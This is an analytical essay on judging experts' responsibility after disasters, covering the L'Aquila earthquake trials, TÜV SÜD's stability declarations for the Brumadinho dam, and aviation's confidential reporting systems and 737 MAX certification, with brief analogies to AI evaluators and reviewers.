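Mackinnon (2014) reported that the scientists had faced jail "for failing to predict a deadly 2009 earthquake". Thousands of scientists had signed petitions against the prosecution, many apparently believing the same thing. But Shore (2012) pointed out in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* that the prosecutor accepted from the start that nobody can predict earthquakes. Alexander (2014), a disaster researcher, also thought much of the international reaction was misguided, because it relied on incomplete, second-hand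 accounts of the proceedings.

In the charge that opens the judgment (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012), prosecutors alleged that the seven men had assessed the risk in an "approximate, generic and ineffective" way and had given the public and local officials "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information. They said this had persuaded 37 named people to stay indoors, where they died, and had led to injuries to five others. They treated the seven as having acted together, so the experts had to answer for De Bernardinis's interview as well as for their own words.

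Some of the prosecutors' argument was weak. For example, they said the experts contradicted themselves by stating that predicting earthquakes is impossible and also "the exact opposite", that no prediction has any scientific basis, but those two statements mean the same thing.

### Why the courts disagreed

The trial lasted 13 months, and on 22 October 2012 Judge Marco Billi sentenced each of the seven to six years in prison. They remained free while they appealed. Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake's date, place or strength, but he held that the experts could have foreseen the risk of one and should have considered L'Aquila's weak buildings and the people living in them. In his 943 pages of reasons, quoted by Physics World, he also blamed the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's "media operation".

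Crispi summarised several objections from Italian lawyers. Billi had not appointed independent experts to establish what a competent seismologist could have concluded at the time. He had also judged each defendant as if they had the whole group's combined expertise, so he held a structural engineer responsible for what a seismologist knew.

In November 2014 the appeal court cleared the six experts. Imperiale and Vanclay compared its reasoning with Billi's:

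| Question | Trial court, 2012 | Appeal court, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the meeting? | An official one, with a public role that everyone present knew about | Advice to the Department, behind closed doors |
| Was the assessment adequate? | No, because it ignored weak buildings and the people exposed | Yes, it was scientifically correct, and the buildings were irrelevant to the meeting's purpose |
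| Who had to inform the public? | The experts shared this duty and should have corrected misleading statements | Only the Department |

The appeal judges looked at what each expert had said and found no evidence that a different assessment had been possible. They also criticised how Billi had derived the rule he said the experts had broken. The civil protection law required officials to forecast and prevent disasters but did not specify how. The appeal court thought Billi had worked backwards from this particular earthquake to a duty that would have covered it, an objection that essentially applies the foresight standard.

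De Bernardinis's case was different because he had spoken to the public on behalf of the department responsible for informing it. The judges still had to decide whether his words had caused anyone's death. Billi had relied on an anthropologist's theory about how official messages shape behaviour, which the appeal court rejected as scientifically unproven. The court relied instead on the ordinary observation that people tend to trust the authorities, and then examined the evidence about each victim. It considered whether the person usually went outside after a shock, whether they had heard De Bernardinis and stayed in because of him, and whether they would otherwise still have been outside at 3.32 am, almost three hours after the last warning shock. The defence argued that the victims had freely chosen to stay inside. The court upheld the conviction for some of the deaths and gave De Bernardinis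 a suspended sentence of two years.

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, confirmed both results on 20 November 2015. It also retreated from its 2010 ruling on the 1998 mudslides in the town of Sarno. That ruling had required officials to plan for the most destructive outcome imaginable, so an expert could hardly call any disaster improbable without risking prosecution if it happened. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), one contributor welcomed the change but doubted that it went far enough.

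Bertolaso went on trial separately. A judge acquitted him in 2016 and found nothing criminal in the telephone call, AGI (2016) reported.

### Was the assessment at fault, or its communication?

An assessment is faulty if the evidence available at the time did not support it, and communication is faulty if it leaves people believing something the assessment did not support. The first trial largely failed to separate the two. By these standards, the experts' estimate of the likelihood was fairly sound, but the official's message was faulty.

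Seismologists generally put the chance of a large earthquake in the days after a tremor like that of 30 March below 1%. Earthquakes cluster, so the chance is much higher than in a quiet week, but "improbable" is still a fair description. If the chance was 1 in 1,000 over the following week, a large earthquake would follow a sound judgment of "improbable" about once in a thousand such weeks.

The experts could have been more precise, though. Barberi was right that small tremors aren't a reliable sign of a large one, but they do make one more likely. In the statements quoted in the charge, none of the experts mentioned this increase or put a number on it. A listener might take "improbable" to mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. A number would also have been harder for an official to turn into "no danger". In Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Forces Geologists to Rethink Risk*, Thomas Jordan, an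 American earth scientist, said the group "got snookered into answering a simple yes or no question".

The best argument for Billi's side concerns the buildings. Engineers routinely work out what would happen to a building if the ground shook, and they don't need to predict an earthquake to do it. Crispi and other critics had asked how anyone could foresee the damage otherwise. The invitation to the meeting called for an analysis of "scientific and civil protection issues", but Imperiale and Vanclay found that the experts spent most of the hour on the tremors. They did not discuss evacuation plans or local preparedness, both of which L'Aquila badly lacked.

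The higher courts replied that the experts at the meeting had known about the poor state of the buildings for at least 20 years. That is a reasonable answer if the purpose was to inform the Department. It would not have helped a family deciding where to sleep, because they were not at the meeting and perhaps didn't know how weak their house was. A 1-in-1,000 risk would not justify evacuating a city, but under the threshold reasoning applied earlier to social workers, it might well justify a cold night in the car for people in a fragile building. Residents already had this easy precaution, and the reassurance persuaded some of them to give it up.

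De Bernardinis's statement would fail the foresight standard even if no earthquake had followed. He gave the interview before the meeting, so he could not have been passing on its conclusions. Any seismologist could have calculated how far off his argument about energy was. His department also had reason to know better, since Bertolaso had objected the day before to an announcement that no more shocks were coming.

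It is less clear what the experts should have done about his message. Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues (2015) argued in *The l'Aquila trial* that the reassurance did not originate at the meeting. Several of them worked at the national geophysics institute that Boschi had headed, so they were hardly neutral, but the timing of the interview supports their argument. The appeal court also found no proof that the experts knew of the Department's plans for a public statement.

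But the scientists did hear Stati say that she was going to reassure people, and Barberi then sat at the press conference. Evidence at the trial showed that Barberi and another expert, Mauro Dolce, phoned Bertolaso that evening to say that the meeting had gone as instructed. Imperiale and Vanclay concluded that the meeting was a political stunt, and accused some of the scientists of "callousness and sycophancy". In *Noi scienziati siamo stati usati io la gente non l'avrei rassicurata* (Caporale, 2014), Boschi said that officials had used the scientists and that he would not have reassured people, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. In a later civil case over the deaths of students, the judges refused damages and found that the evidence did not confirm that anyone except De Bernardinis had aimed beforehand to reassure the public, according to L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila,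 nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024).

Barberi, at least, probably should have told the press plainly that a large earthquake remained possible. He could have known that at the time, and saying it would have taken one sentence. But failing to say it falls far short of manslaughter. AI evaluators can face the same choice about whether to speak up when a developer publicises their clean result without the limits they attached to it.

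### Effects on later advice

After the 2012 verdict, the physicist Luciano Maiani, who then led the Major Risks Commission, and several other members announced their resignations in protest. Within days, Nerlich (2012) collected the fears of scientists abroad that seismologists would refuse to work for the Italian state, advisers would stop speaking openly, and officials would issue many more warnings as a precaution.

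Little data exists to test these predictions. Amato, Cocco and colleagues wrote in *The L'Aquila trial* (2013) that the verdict was having a "tremendous impact" on how scientists advised decision-makers. They were well placed to see this, but they worked at the same institute as two of the convicted men and were writing only months after the verdict.

Fear of prosecution may well have contributed to an earthquake alert in early 2013, soon after the L'Aquila verdict. After tremors in Garfagnana, a mountainous part of Tuscany, the authorities advised residents to leave their homes for the night, and thousands did. No large earthquake followed, but even a sensible alert about a 1% risk would be a false alarm 99 times in 100. To judge whether this was defensive caution, one would have to know what probability the officials were given and whether they would have acted on it before the trial.

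Changes to the advisory system are better documented, but the trial did not cause all of them. Soon after the earthquake, the government had Bertolaso appoint the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection, chaired by Jordan, to report on short-term forecasting and how officials should use it. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, appeared in October 2009, eight months before prosecutors indicted anyone. The Major Risks Commission, however, was reorganised after the trial. An Italian geologist interviewed in Scienza in rete's *Italian geologist reflects on tragedy of 2009 earthquake* said the reorganisation had profoundly changed the commission's structure, responsibilities and procedures and made things clearer. The geologist also described continuing fear, and confusion among scientists, officials and citizens about who was supposed to do what.

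## The Brumadinho dam and the inspectors who declared it stable

The engineers who inspected a mining dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, in 2018 are harder to defend than the L'Aquila experts, who gave a fairly sound estimate of a danger that nobody could measure well. The engineers calculated the dam's margin of safety, got a figure below the minimum they had been expecting to apply, and declared the dam stable anyway. It collapsed in January 2019 and killed 272 people, counting two unborn children.

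### How mining waste turns to liquid

Iron mines produce a wet, sandy waste called tailings. The mining company Vale kept some of its tailings behind Dam I at its Córrego do Feijão mine, near Brumadinho in the state of Minas Gerais. The dam's owners had raised it in stages since the 1970s, building each new wall partly on top of the tailings behind the last one. This "upstream" method is cheap, but the waste has to help support the dam.

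Sand is strong when its grains press hard against each other. Water in the gaps carries part of the load, so the grains press less hard as the water pressure rises. Engineers write the strength as

strength = (*σ* − *u*) × tan *φ*,

where *σ* is the pressure from the material above, *u* is the water pressure and *φ* describes the friction between grains. If *σ* is 500 units and *u* is 200, the grains carry 300. If *u* jumps to 400, they carry only 100, and the sand has lost two thirds of its strength.

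When the load changes slowly, water has time to drain and the pressure stays steady. But loose grains tend to pack closer together when something makes them slide. If the sand is saturated and moves too fast for the water to escape, the water pressure rises sharply. Engineers call this undrained loading. The weakened sand passes its load to the sand next to it, which weakens in turn, and a slope that looked solid can flow like a liquid. This is called liquefaction, and it can happen without an earthquake.

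The *factor of safety* is a slope's strength divided by the strength needed to hold it up. At 1, the slope is about to fail. Engineers commonly recommend at least 1.3 for undrained loading. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 for Dam I, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019). The surface along which the dam would slip ran from its top almost to its foundation, so liquefaction would make the whole dam collapse at once.

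A loss of about 8% of the tailings' strength would bring a factor of 1.09 down to 1, whereas a factor of 1.3 allows a loss of 23%. The margin also has to cover mistakes in the calculation. Suppose that such calculations are typically off by 10%, with errors following a bell curve. The chance that the true factor is below 1 would then be about 20% for a calculated 1.09, and about 1% for a calculated 1.3. (That is not the chance of a collapse, because something still has to set off the undrained loading.)

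The real error may well have been larger than 10%. World Mine Tailings Failures noted that the calculation depended on unreliable water-pressure readings. None of the instruments for detecting movement inside the dam had been installed correctly, and the inspectors had no information about what might trigger liquefaction.

### Two declarations in 2018

Brazilian mine owners had to send the regulator periodic declarations that their dams were stable. Vale chose and paid the firms that inspected Dam I, as AI developers do with some of their auditors. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary signed declarations for the dam in June and September 2018.

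Investigators later seized emails showing what the engineers had thought beforehand. Hill (2019), in *Brazil dam*, reported for the BBC that TÜV SÜD employees had known about liquefaction at the dam, presumably meaning the risk of it, for around a year, and that their analyses fell short of the official level for certifying the dam. In May 2018 one engineer told colleagues that the dam would probably come out below 1.3. If it did, he wrote, they strictly could not sign, and refusing would stop work at the mine. He expected Vale to pressure them, as usual, and ask whether they would sign anyway.

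Fox News (2019), relaying the BBC's findings, reported that TÜV SÜD changed its certification process after its staff acknowledged that the dam was unlikely to pass. The most important change was to the pass mark. In the June review, the engineers cited academic work and treated 1.05 as sufficient, so the dam passed with 1.09.

Two other firms had been stricter. State prosecutors say that the consultancy Potamos, which worked on the dam before TÜV SÜD's declarations, calculated a safety factor of 1.06 and wanted to keep the minimum at 1.3. Vale had hired Tractebel for the September inspection, but Tractebel would not declare the dam stable, so Vale turned to TÜV SÜD, which had already declared it stable in June.

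After the collapse, a TÜV SÜD engineer told police that a Vale manager had asked him in a meeting whether the firm was going to sign or not. He said he took this as pressure, with the contract at risk. He was under arrest and had an obvious reason to say this, but the email from May 2018 supports his account, and it was written before the collapse, so it can't have been meant as an excuse for it.

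The inspectors recorded some of their worries. In their report, last updated in August 2018, they listed cracks in drainage channels and recommended a monitoring system that could detect tiny movements in the soil, according to Insurance Journal (2019). They also stated that the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability. But the stability declaration was a yes-or-no document, as BTW Media pointed out, and left no room for a marginal result. An AI evaluator who puts the caveats in an appendix and "passed" on the front page creates the same problem.

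### The collapse and the defence

The dam gave way at about 12.28 pm on 25 January 2019. The mine's offices and canteen stood directly below it, and many of the dead were workers at lunch. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019) had unusually good video to work from for their *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*. According to NS Energy's summary of their findings, the face of the dam collapsed in 10 seconds, and nearly 10 million cubic metres of tailings poured out in less than five minutes. Drone footage from seven days earlier showed no problem, and the instruments had recorded no significant movement.

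The panel concluded that the dam was "marginally stable". Its tailings were slowly deforming under constant load, a process called creep, and heavy rain had weakened the material above the water level. Creep and this weakening were together enough to start the collapse, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel*. Petley (2020), in *Brumadinho*, explained that the failure began near the crest and spread very rapidly through the whole structure. Vale had commissioned the panel, which did not assess anyone's responsibility.

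A crew from the survey company Fugro was drilling into the dam on the day it collapsed. Brazil's labour inspectorate, the Auditoria Fiscal do Trabalho, included drilling with water among the possible causes it examined, and researchers in Barcelona later concluded that the drilling could have set off the liquefaction.

Lawyers for the accused call the rupture unforeseeable and blame the Fugro survey, according to Particle.news' *Federal Court Opens Hearings in Brumadinho Dam Collapse Case*. They have a point about the timing, because nobody looking at the dam on 24 January could have known that it would fail the next day, and an inspector in September could not have known that a drill would be running in January.

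But an inspector doesn't need to foresee the trigger. Dams are required to have a margin because triggers are hard to predict, and a dam with a margin of 9% is exposed to many of them. The suddenness of the collapse also counts against relying on monitoring. Liquefaction can happen without warning, so engineers can't safely accept a thin margin and expect to see trouble coming.

TÜV SÜD's better argument is that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time, and the technical standard then in force left the minimum for undrained loading to the engineer's judgement. If so, 1.3 was a professional recommendation, and the BBC overstated the case by calling the level "official". This argument might well matter to a court, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the engineers' judgement, because they had intended to apply 1.3 until they saw that the dam would probably fail it.

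TÜV SÜD has also argued, in a public response, that the declaration described the dam's condition when it was sent to Vale and that a very comprehensive report came with it. Conditions can change after an inspection, but the figure was 1.09 at the time of signing.

### Judging the engineers without the collapse

Someone reading the 2018 file would find four problems with it even if the drill had missed the weak spot, the rains had been light, and Dam I were still standing. The calculated safety margin was far below the usual recommendation, and the measurements behind it were unreliable. The engineers had lowered the pass mark when the dam looked likely to miss it, and one of them had written that the client would press them to sign.

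Separating what was on record in 2018 from what experts established later shows which criticisms are fair:

| | On record before the collapse | Established afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Undrained factor of 1.09 | The dam was only marginally stable |
| Water | High level, poor drainage, unreliable pressure data | Rain had weakened the material above the water level |
| Brittleness | Known danger of liquefaction | Iron had bonded the grains, making the tailings very brittle |
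| Trigger | No information about likely triggers | Creep and rain, or possibly drilling |

It would be unfair to blame the inspectors for missing the iron bonding. Peter Robertson, who chaired the expert panel, said that Vale had been less aware of this problem and that tailings are difficult to sample. A critic should also give Vale and its consultants some credit because, according to Robertson, they knew about the high water and were slowly lowering it (Claims Journal, *Vale Report Blames Water Level for Brazil Mining Waste Dam Disaster*, 2019).

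Hospital managers who apply the substitution test usually have to imagine what a colleague would have done, but here Tractebel had faced the same decision. It looked at the same dam for the same client in the same year and declined to sign a declaration that the dam was stable. Nobody knew the outcome at the time, so hindsight cannot explain why Tractebel decided differently from the inspectors who signed.

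Hindsight can still bias a judgment based on the emails, because investigators chose them from a much larger correspondence after the collapse. A fair assessor would want the whole exchange, including any technical case for 1.05. The engineers may have honestly persuaded themselves that 1.05 was enough. But a reviewer who relaxes a standard after seeing the result of the analysis should give readers a very good explanation where they will see it.

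Vale's own risk calculation, in another document from 2018, put the chance of the dam failing at about 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the maximum its policy allowed. On that estimate, a competent engineer could have expected the dam to survive for many years. But the estimate can't have been very reliable, because the people inspecting the dam had no information about what might trigger a failure. Even if the estimate was correct, the risk was high enough to justify moving the canteen.

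World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History* reports that the dam's problems went back to at least 1993 and that inspectors affirmed its stability year after year. The dam's survival through those years probably made it easier for inspectors to keep declaring it stable.

None of this makes the inspectors solely responsible. Vale chose to keep people working below the dam, and it could replace an inspector who refused to declare the dam stable. Botelho (2023), in *Vale's industrial disaster in Brumadinho*, blamed the disaster on political, financial and organisational decisions that looked good in the short term. Brasil de Fato reported that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has upheld a fine of 86 million reais against Vale for withholding information about the dam's stability.

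### The cases in Brazil and Germany

No court has yet convicted anyone over the deaths. In January 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with intentional homicide. According to Itabira Online, 11 were linked to Vale and five to TÜV SÜD. Under the Brazilian doctrine of *dolo eventual*, someone who knowingly accepts the risk of causing death can be guilty of intentional homicide. The prosecutors do not claim that the accused wanted anyone to die.

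The case later moved to the federal courts. Hearings opened in Belo Horizonte in February 2026 and should run until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury, according to Agência Brasil (2026). In April the Superior Court of Justice reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of evidence. That brought the number of accused back to 16, according to The Northern Miner's *Brazil court re-charges former Vale CEO*. Costa (2026) reported in *Brumadinho* that three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale asked the Superior Court of Justice in June to throw out the proceedings.

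In Munich, about 1,500 survivors, relatives and others are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. They argue that if the company had refused to certify the dam, towns would have evacuated and people would have been kept out of the mine. On 2 December 2026 the court began hearing three engineers as witnesses. The claimants' lawyer said that the decision to certify came immediately after Brazilian staff had shown a German engineer a presentation about their doubts (Knauth (2026), in *Unfall*). If the evidence confirms this, others would share responsibility with the two people who signed.

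The court still has to decide whether the German parent company is liable for what happened in Brazil. It was also waiting for technical reports as late as the end of November, according to the Catholic news agency KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026). Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019 but haven't decided whether to charge him. The time limit for doing so expires in January 2029, according to the human rights group ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* (2026).

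### Inspectors who stopped signing

Four days after the collapse, police arrested two TÜV SÜD engineers. Every dam inspector in Brazil could see what a signature might now cost.

The effect was quick. On 8 February 2019, nearly 500 people had to leave their homes in Barão de Cocais, also in Minas Gerais, after the consultancy Walm declined to declare another Vale dam stable. By the next deadline for declarations, at the end of March, more than 50 Brazilian mining dams, well over a dozen of them Vale's, had no valid one, and the National Mining Agency barred them from taking in more waste. These totals include both dams whose owners sent nothing and dams that an inspector had examined but would not declare stable.

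Vale said that its outside auditors had reanalyzed the data using more conservative assumptions about the strength of the tailings. The auditors may have done this because they feared prison or because they were belatedly correcting assumptions they had learned were wrong, and Vale's explanation fits both equally well. The collapse was also evidence about the risks of upstream dams, so a sensible inspector would have become more cautious even with no threat of arrest.

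The rules changed at the same time. During 2019 the agency banned upstream dams, ordered owners to dismantle the existing ones, and made a safety factor of 1.3 the binding minimum for undrained loading. A dam with a safety factor of 1.2 could therefore pass under the old rules and fail under the new ones even if the inspector's attitude hadn't changed. A 2020 law confirmed the ban and raised the maximum fine to one billion reais. Later rules also require the most senior person at the mining company to sign the declaration, so the outside engineer no longer carries the risk alone.

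One way to tell the two motives apart would be to recalculate the factor of safety for each dam that inspectors refused to declare stable, using only the data available in 2018. If the result was below 1.3, the refusal was overdue. If the dam passed comfortably and nothing new had been found since, the inspector was probably protecting himself. Overdue honesty seems the better explanation for dams like Dam I, because engineers were already recommending 1.3 before the collapse and at least one firm had refused to go lower, but it may not explain all the other refusals.

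The dam above Barão de Cocais did not collapse in the years that followed. As with the earthquake alert in Garfagnana, that does not make Walm's refusal a mistake, but the precaution was still hard on the families who had left, many of whom could not go home.

Tractebel refused to sign the stability declaration in 2018, but this did not protect anyone in the canteen when the dam collapsed, because Vale could hire another firm that would sign. For an inspector's refusal to protect people, the regulator has to hear about it before the client finds a replacement.

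## Aviation's separation of investigation from blame

For about fifty years, aviation authorities have tried to separate the question of what caused an accident or near miss from the question of who deserves punishment for it. They do this to encourage people to pass warnings to someone who can act on them, because people have a good reason to keep quiet if they expect the findings about cause to determine who is punished.

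### Two kinds of inquiry

The country where an airliner crashes normally investigates under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, maintains the annex. Under *Annex 13* (2024), the only objective of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Countries can still prosecute people and courts can still award damages, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires such proceedings to be separate from the investigation.

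The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over that accident. But eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* distinguishes the board's report, which gives the probable cause, from its investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. A bereaved family's lawyer can therefore show a jury what the investigators found, but not what the board concluded. England's "safe space" for health investigations does almost the reverse, publishing the conclusions and protecting what staff said.

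The American rule gives some protection against hindsight, because the board may identify causes that nobody could reasonably have noticed beforehand, and a jury could mistake the failure to notice them for negligence. The rule mentions only civil damages, though, so it offers no protection from prosecutors.

### NASA's bargain with pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. Christensen (2007) writes in *Learning from Incidents* that the crash led to the first American reporting system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started the system in April 1975 but soon decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which cannot punish them.

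The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms for reporting. A pilot or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and removes anything in the account that could identify people. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone.

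The FAA might still learn of the mistake in some other way, for example from radar. It can then find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
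- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

Excluding accidents means that luck still matters, as it did for Nagel's driver. If two pilots make the same mistake on a runway and one hits a vehicle, only the other can have the penalty waived. The exclusion has a practical reason, since a confidential report adds little when investigators will examine the wreckage anyway. But it shows that the FAA offers leniency in exchange for information it would not otherwise get, which is different from judging the two pilots fairly.

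### What happened in Denmark

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced its aviation regulator to reveal the contents of safety reports. According to Christensen, who worked for the regulator, half as many reports were filed in 1998 as in 1996. Controllers were also reluctant to report losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together, because they might be punished for their own part in them. In 2000 the head of their association explained the problem on prime-time television, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law.

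The new law made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of penalty. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that reporters get immunity if they report within 72 hours, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaching confidentiality and failing to report are both offences. An employer may still retrain a controller or remove them from duty if a report reveals a lack of competence, but not as a punishment.

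Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Denmark's air traffic control company, Naviair, reported the results in 2003. GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group that published his account, says controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before. The totals are not directly comparable because the earlier 15 reports were all losses of separation. Controllers reported 40 to 50 of those in the first year, about three times as many as before. The other 900 or so reports were of kinds that controllers had not previously filed, including small deviations and technical faults.

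The law also made it illegal not to report, so even the threefold rise cannot be credited to immunity alone. Pilots' reports rose less, by just over 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), an ICAO paper that Denmark presented.

Events in the Netherlands support the view that fear discourages reporting. In 1998 a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported in *Flight International* that controllers then filed half as many incident reports. Reports fell after exposure in Denmark and after a prosecution in the Netherlands, and rose when Denmark introduced protection. Together, these changes are more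 convincing than the Danish increase alone, although most of the figures come from organisations that wanted the protection.

### Why more reports do not prove more safety

The number of reports alone doesn't show whether flying became safer, more dangerous or neither, because it depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. If Denmark had 50 losses of separation both before and after the law, a rise from 15 reports to 45 would mean that controllers went from reporting 30% of them to reporting 90%. But reports could have risen by the same amount if incidents had fallen from 100 to 50 or risen from 20 to 50.

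Accidents would be a better measure, but they are too rare. If air traffic control in a small country contributes to one fatal accident every 20 years on average, there is a 78% chance of no such accident in the first five years of a new law, even if the law achieves nothing. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, made the same point about very safe industries in general, where serious events are too infrequent for a fall in their number to show that the industry has learned.

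The closest Danish evidence concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Reports showed a problem among private pilots, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator began a campaign in autumn 2002. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 in the following years. The initial rise may well have come from pilots paying more attention to the problem. The later fall looks like a real improvement, since there is no sign that Danish reporting collapsed overall. But these were incidents, not accidents, and nobody has shown that the Danish law prevented a crash.

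Dekker and Laursen also found that punishment can make reports worse without making them rarer. They followed an unnamed organisation with 400 front-line operators for two years as it replaced reports to line managers with confidential reports to fellow operators. Under the old system, staff readily confessed to errors because a quick confession and a reprimand ended the matter. One admitted, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and said the manager had encouraged this. After the change, staff filed more reports and included more useful detail. They said they were more willing to report mainly because they could now make a difference, and less because they no longer feared punishment.

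Dekker and Laursen studied only one organisation and were closely involved with its new safety staff. But their account of the old system closely resembles what some British doctors described after the Bawa-Garba case. Those doctors kept filling in their portfolios but left out the awkward parts. An AI company that counts its testers' incident reports could likewise get a reassuring total while learning very little.

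### Where European protection stops

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* requires pilots, controllers, people who design aircraft, people who sign airworthiness certificates and many others to report dangerous events. It defines a just culture as one that does not punish people for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. English hospitals have also tried to create a just culture.

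Employers may not penalise someone because of what a report contains, and nobody may use a report against the reporter in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Governments may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they know about only through a report. These protections do not apply if the person committed wilful misconduct, or showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

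The regulation's larger gaps concern court cases. National criminal law takes priority over it, so a prosecutor may still be able to act, and victims can still sue for damages. Member states can choose to extend the protection to criminal and civil cases. Protection that leaves criminal law unchanged may not reassure people much. New Zealand's aviation authority, for example, chose to act only against recklessness, but carelessness was still illegal under its legislation, and the authority believed that this made many people hesitate to report.

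One passage of the EU regulation deals with the officials who assess incoming reports, whose work is closer to an AI safety reviewer's than a pilot's is. An official might decide that a small reported fault needs no action, and the fault might then cause a crash. The preamble states that governments should not take such officials to court over decisions that hindsight proves wrong, if the decisions were "proportional and appropriate" on the information available at the time. This is effectively the foresight standard, but the protection is weak because a preamble guides how a law is read without creating a right, and this one again defers to national criminal law.

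### The 737 MAX and the reviewers who were not told

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor.

The FAA delegates some of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who check parts of the design on its behalf. A Boeing employee doing this work answers to the FAA but is paid by Boeing. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had only 47 staff, according to World of Aviation. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among the five main problems that a congressional investigation identified, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment.

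The Transportation Department inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, complained that "it was compliant and people died", as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS error in about four seconds, although its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. A reviewer who only checked that Boeing had completed each required step could have missed this problem.

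A different FAA group decided how much training pilots needed to move from the previous 737 to the MAX. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, was responsible for telling this group how the two planes differed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, he discovered an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and deliberately kept it from the group. The FAA evaluators deleted every mention of MCAS from their final report in July 2017, and U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too.

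Prosecutors charged Forkner with six counts of fraud in October 2021, and two were dropped before the trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about critical changes and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. On 23 March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit him of the remaining four counts. Godlewski reported in *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case* that one juror thought the real problem was a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". No other Boeing employee faced criminal charges, although the company had already agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement over misleading the FAA.

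The acquittal means that nobody should treat Forkner as a proven liar, but it doesn't alter what the FAA's evaluators knew. They lacked the information whether he hid it or never had it himself. Other people at the FAA made decisions with much more in front of them:

| Decision | What the FAA people deciding knew | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators remove MCAS from the training report, July 2017 | Nothing about the important change to it | Should they have asked more questions? |
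| Managers overrule the FAA's technical experts | The experts' objections | What reasons did they have at the time? |
| The FAA lets the MAX keep flying after the first crash | That MCAS had been operating, and that it had changed | Why did they think the risk of waiting was acceptable? |

Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled the agency's experts "at the behest of Boeing". One dispute was over protecting the MAX's rudder cables, which played no part in either crash. If the managers had no good technical reason to overrule the experts, they made a bad decision that happened to do no harm. A manager can legitimately disagree with an expert, but should be able to point to an argument written down at the time.

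When a reviewer lacked information, it helps to ask whether the missing fact would have changed the decision. The FAA's evaluators started reviewing MCAS once they learned of the change, but by then they also knew that an aircraft had crashed, so their response doesn't show what they would have done in 2016. A blind review of the original file, with the missing fact added, would be a fairer test.

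Reviewers who lack information can still be at fault if they had reason to suspect a gap and didn't ask, or if they hid how much they relied on the company's claims. But if they asked reasonable questions and got incomplete answers, most of the responsibility lies with whoever had the information. Protected reporting would have helped only if someone at Boeing had wanted to report the problem. It does little to stop a company that benefits from keeping its reviewer uninformed, so reviewers also need a legal right to the evidence, with penalties for withholding it.

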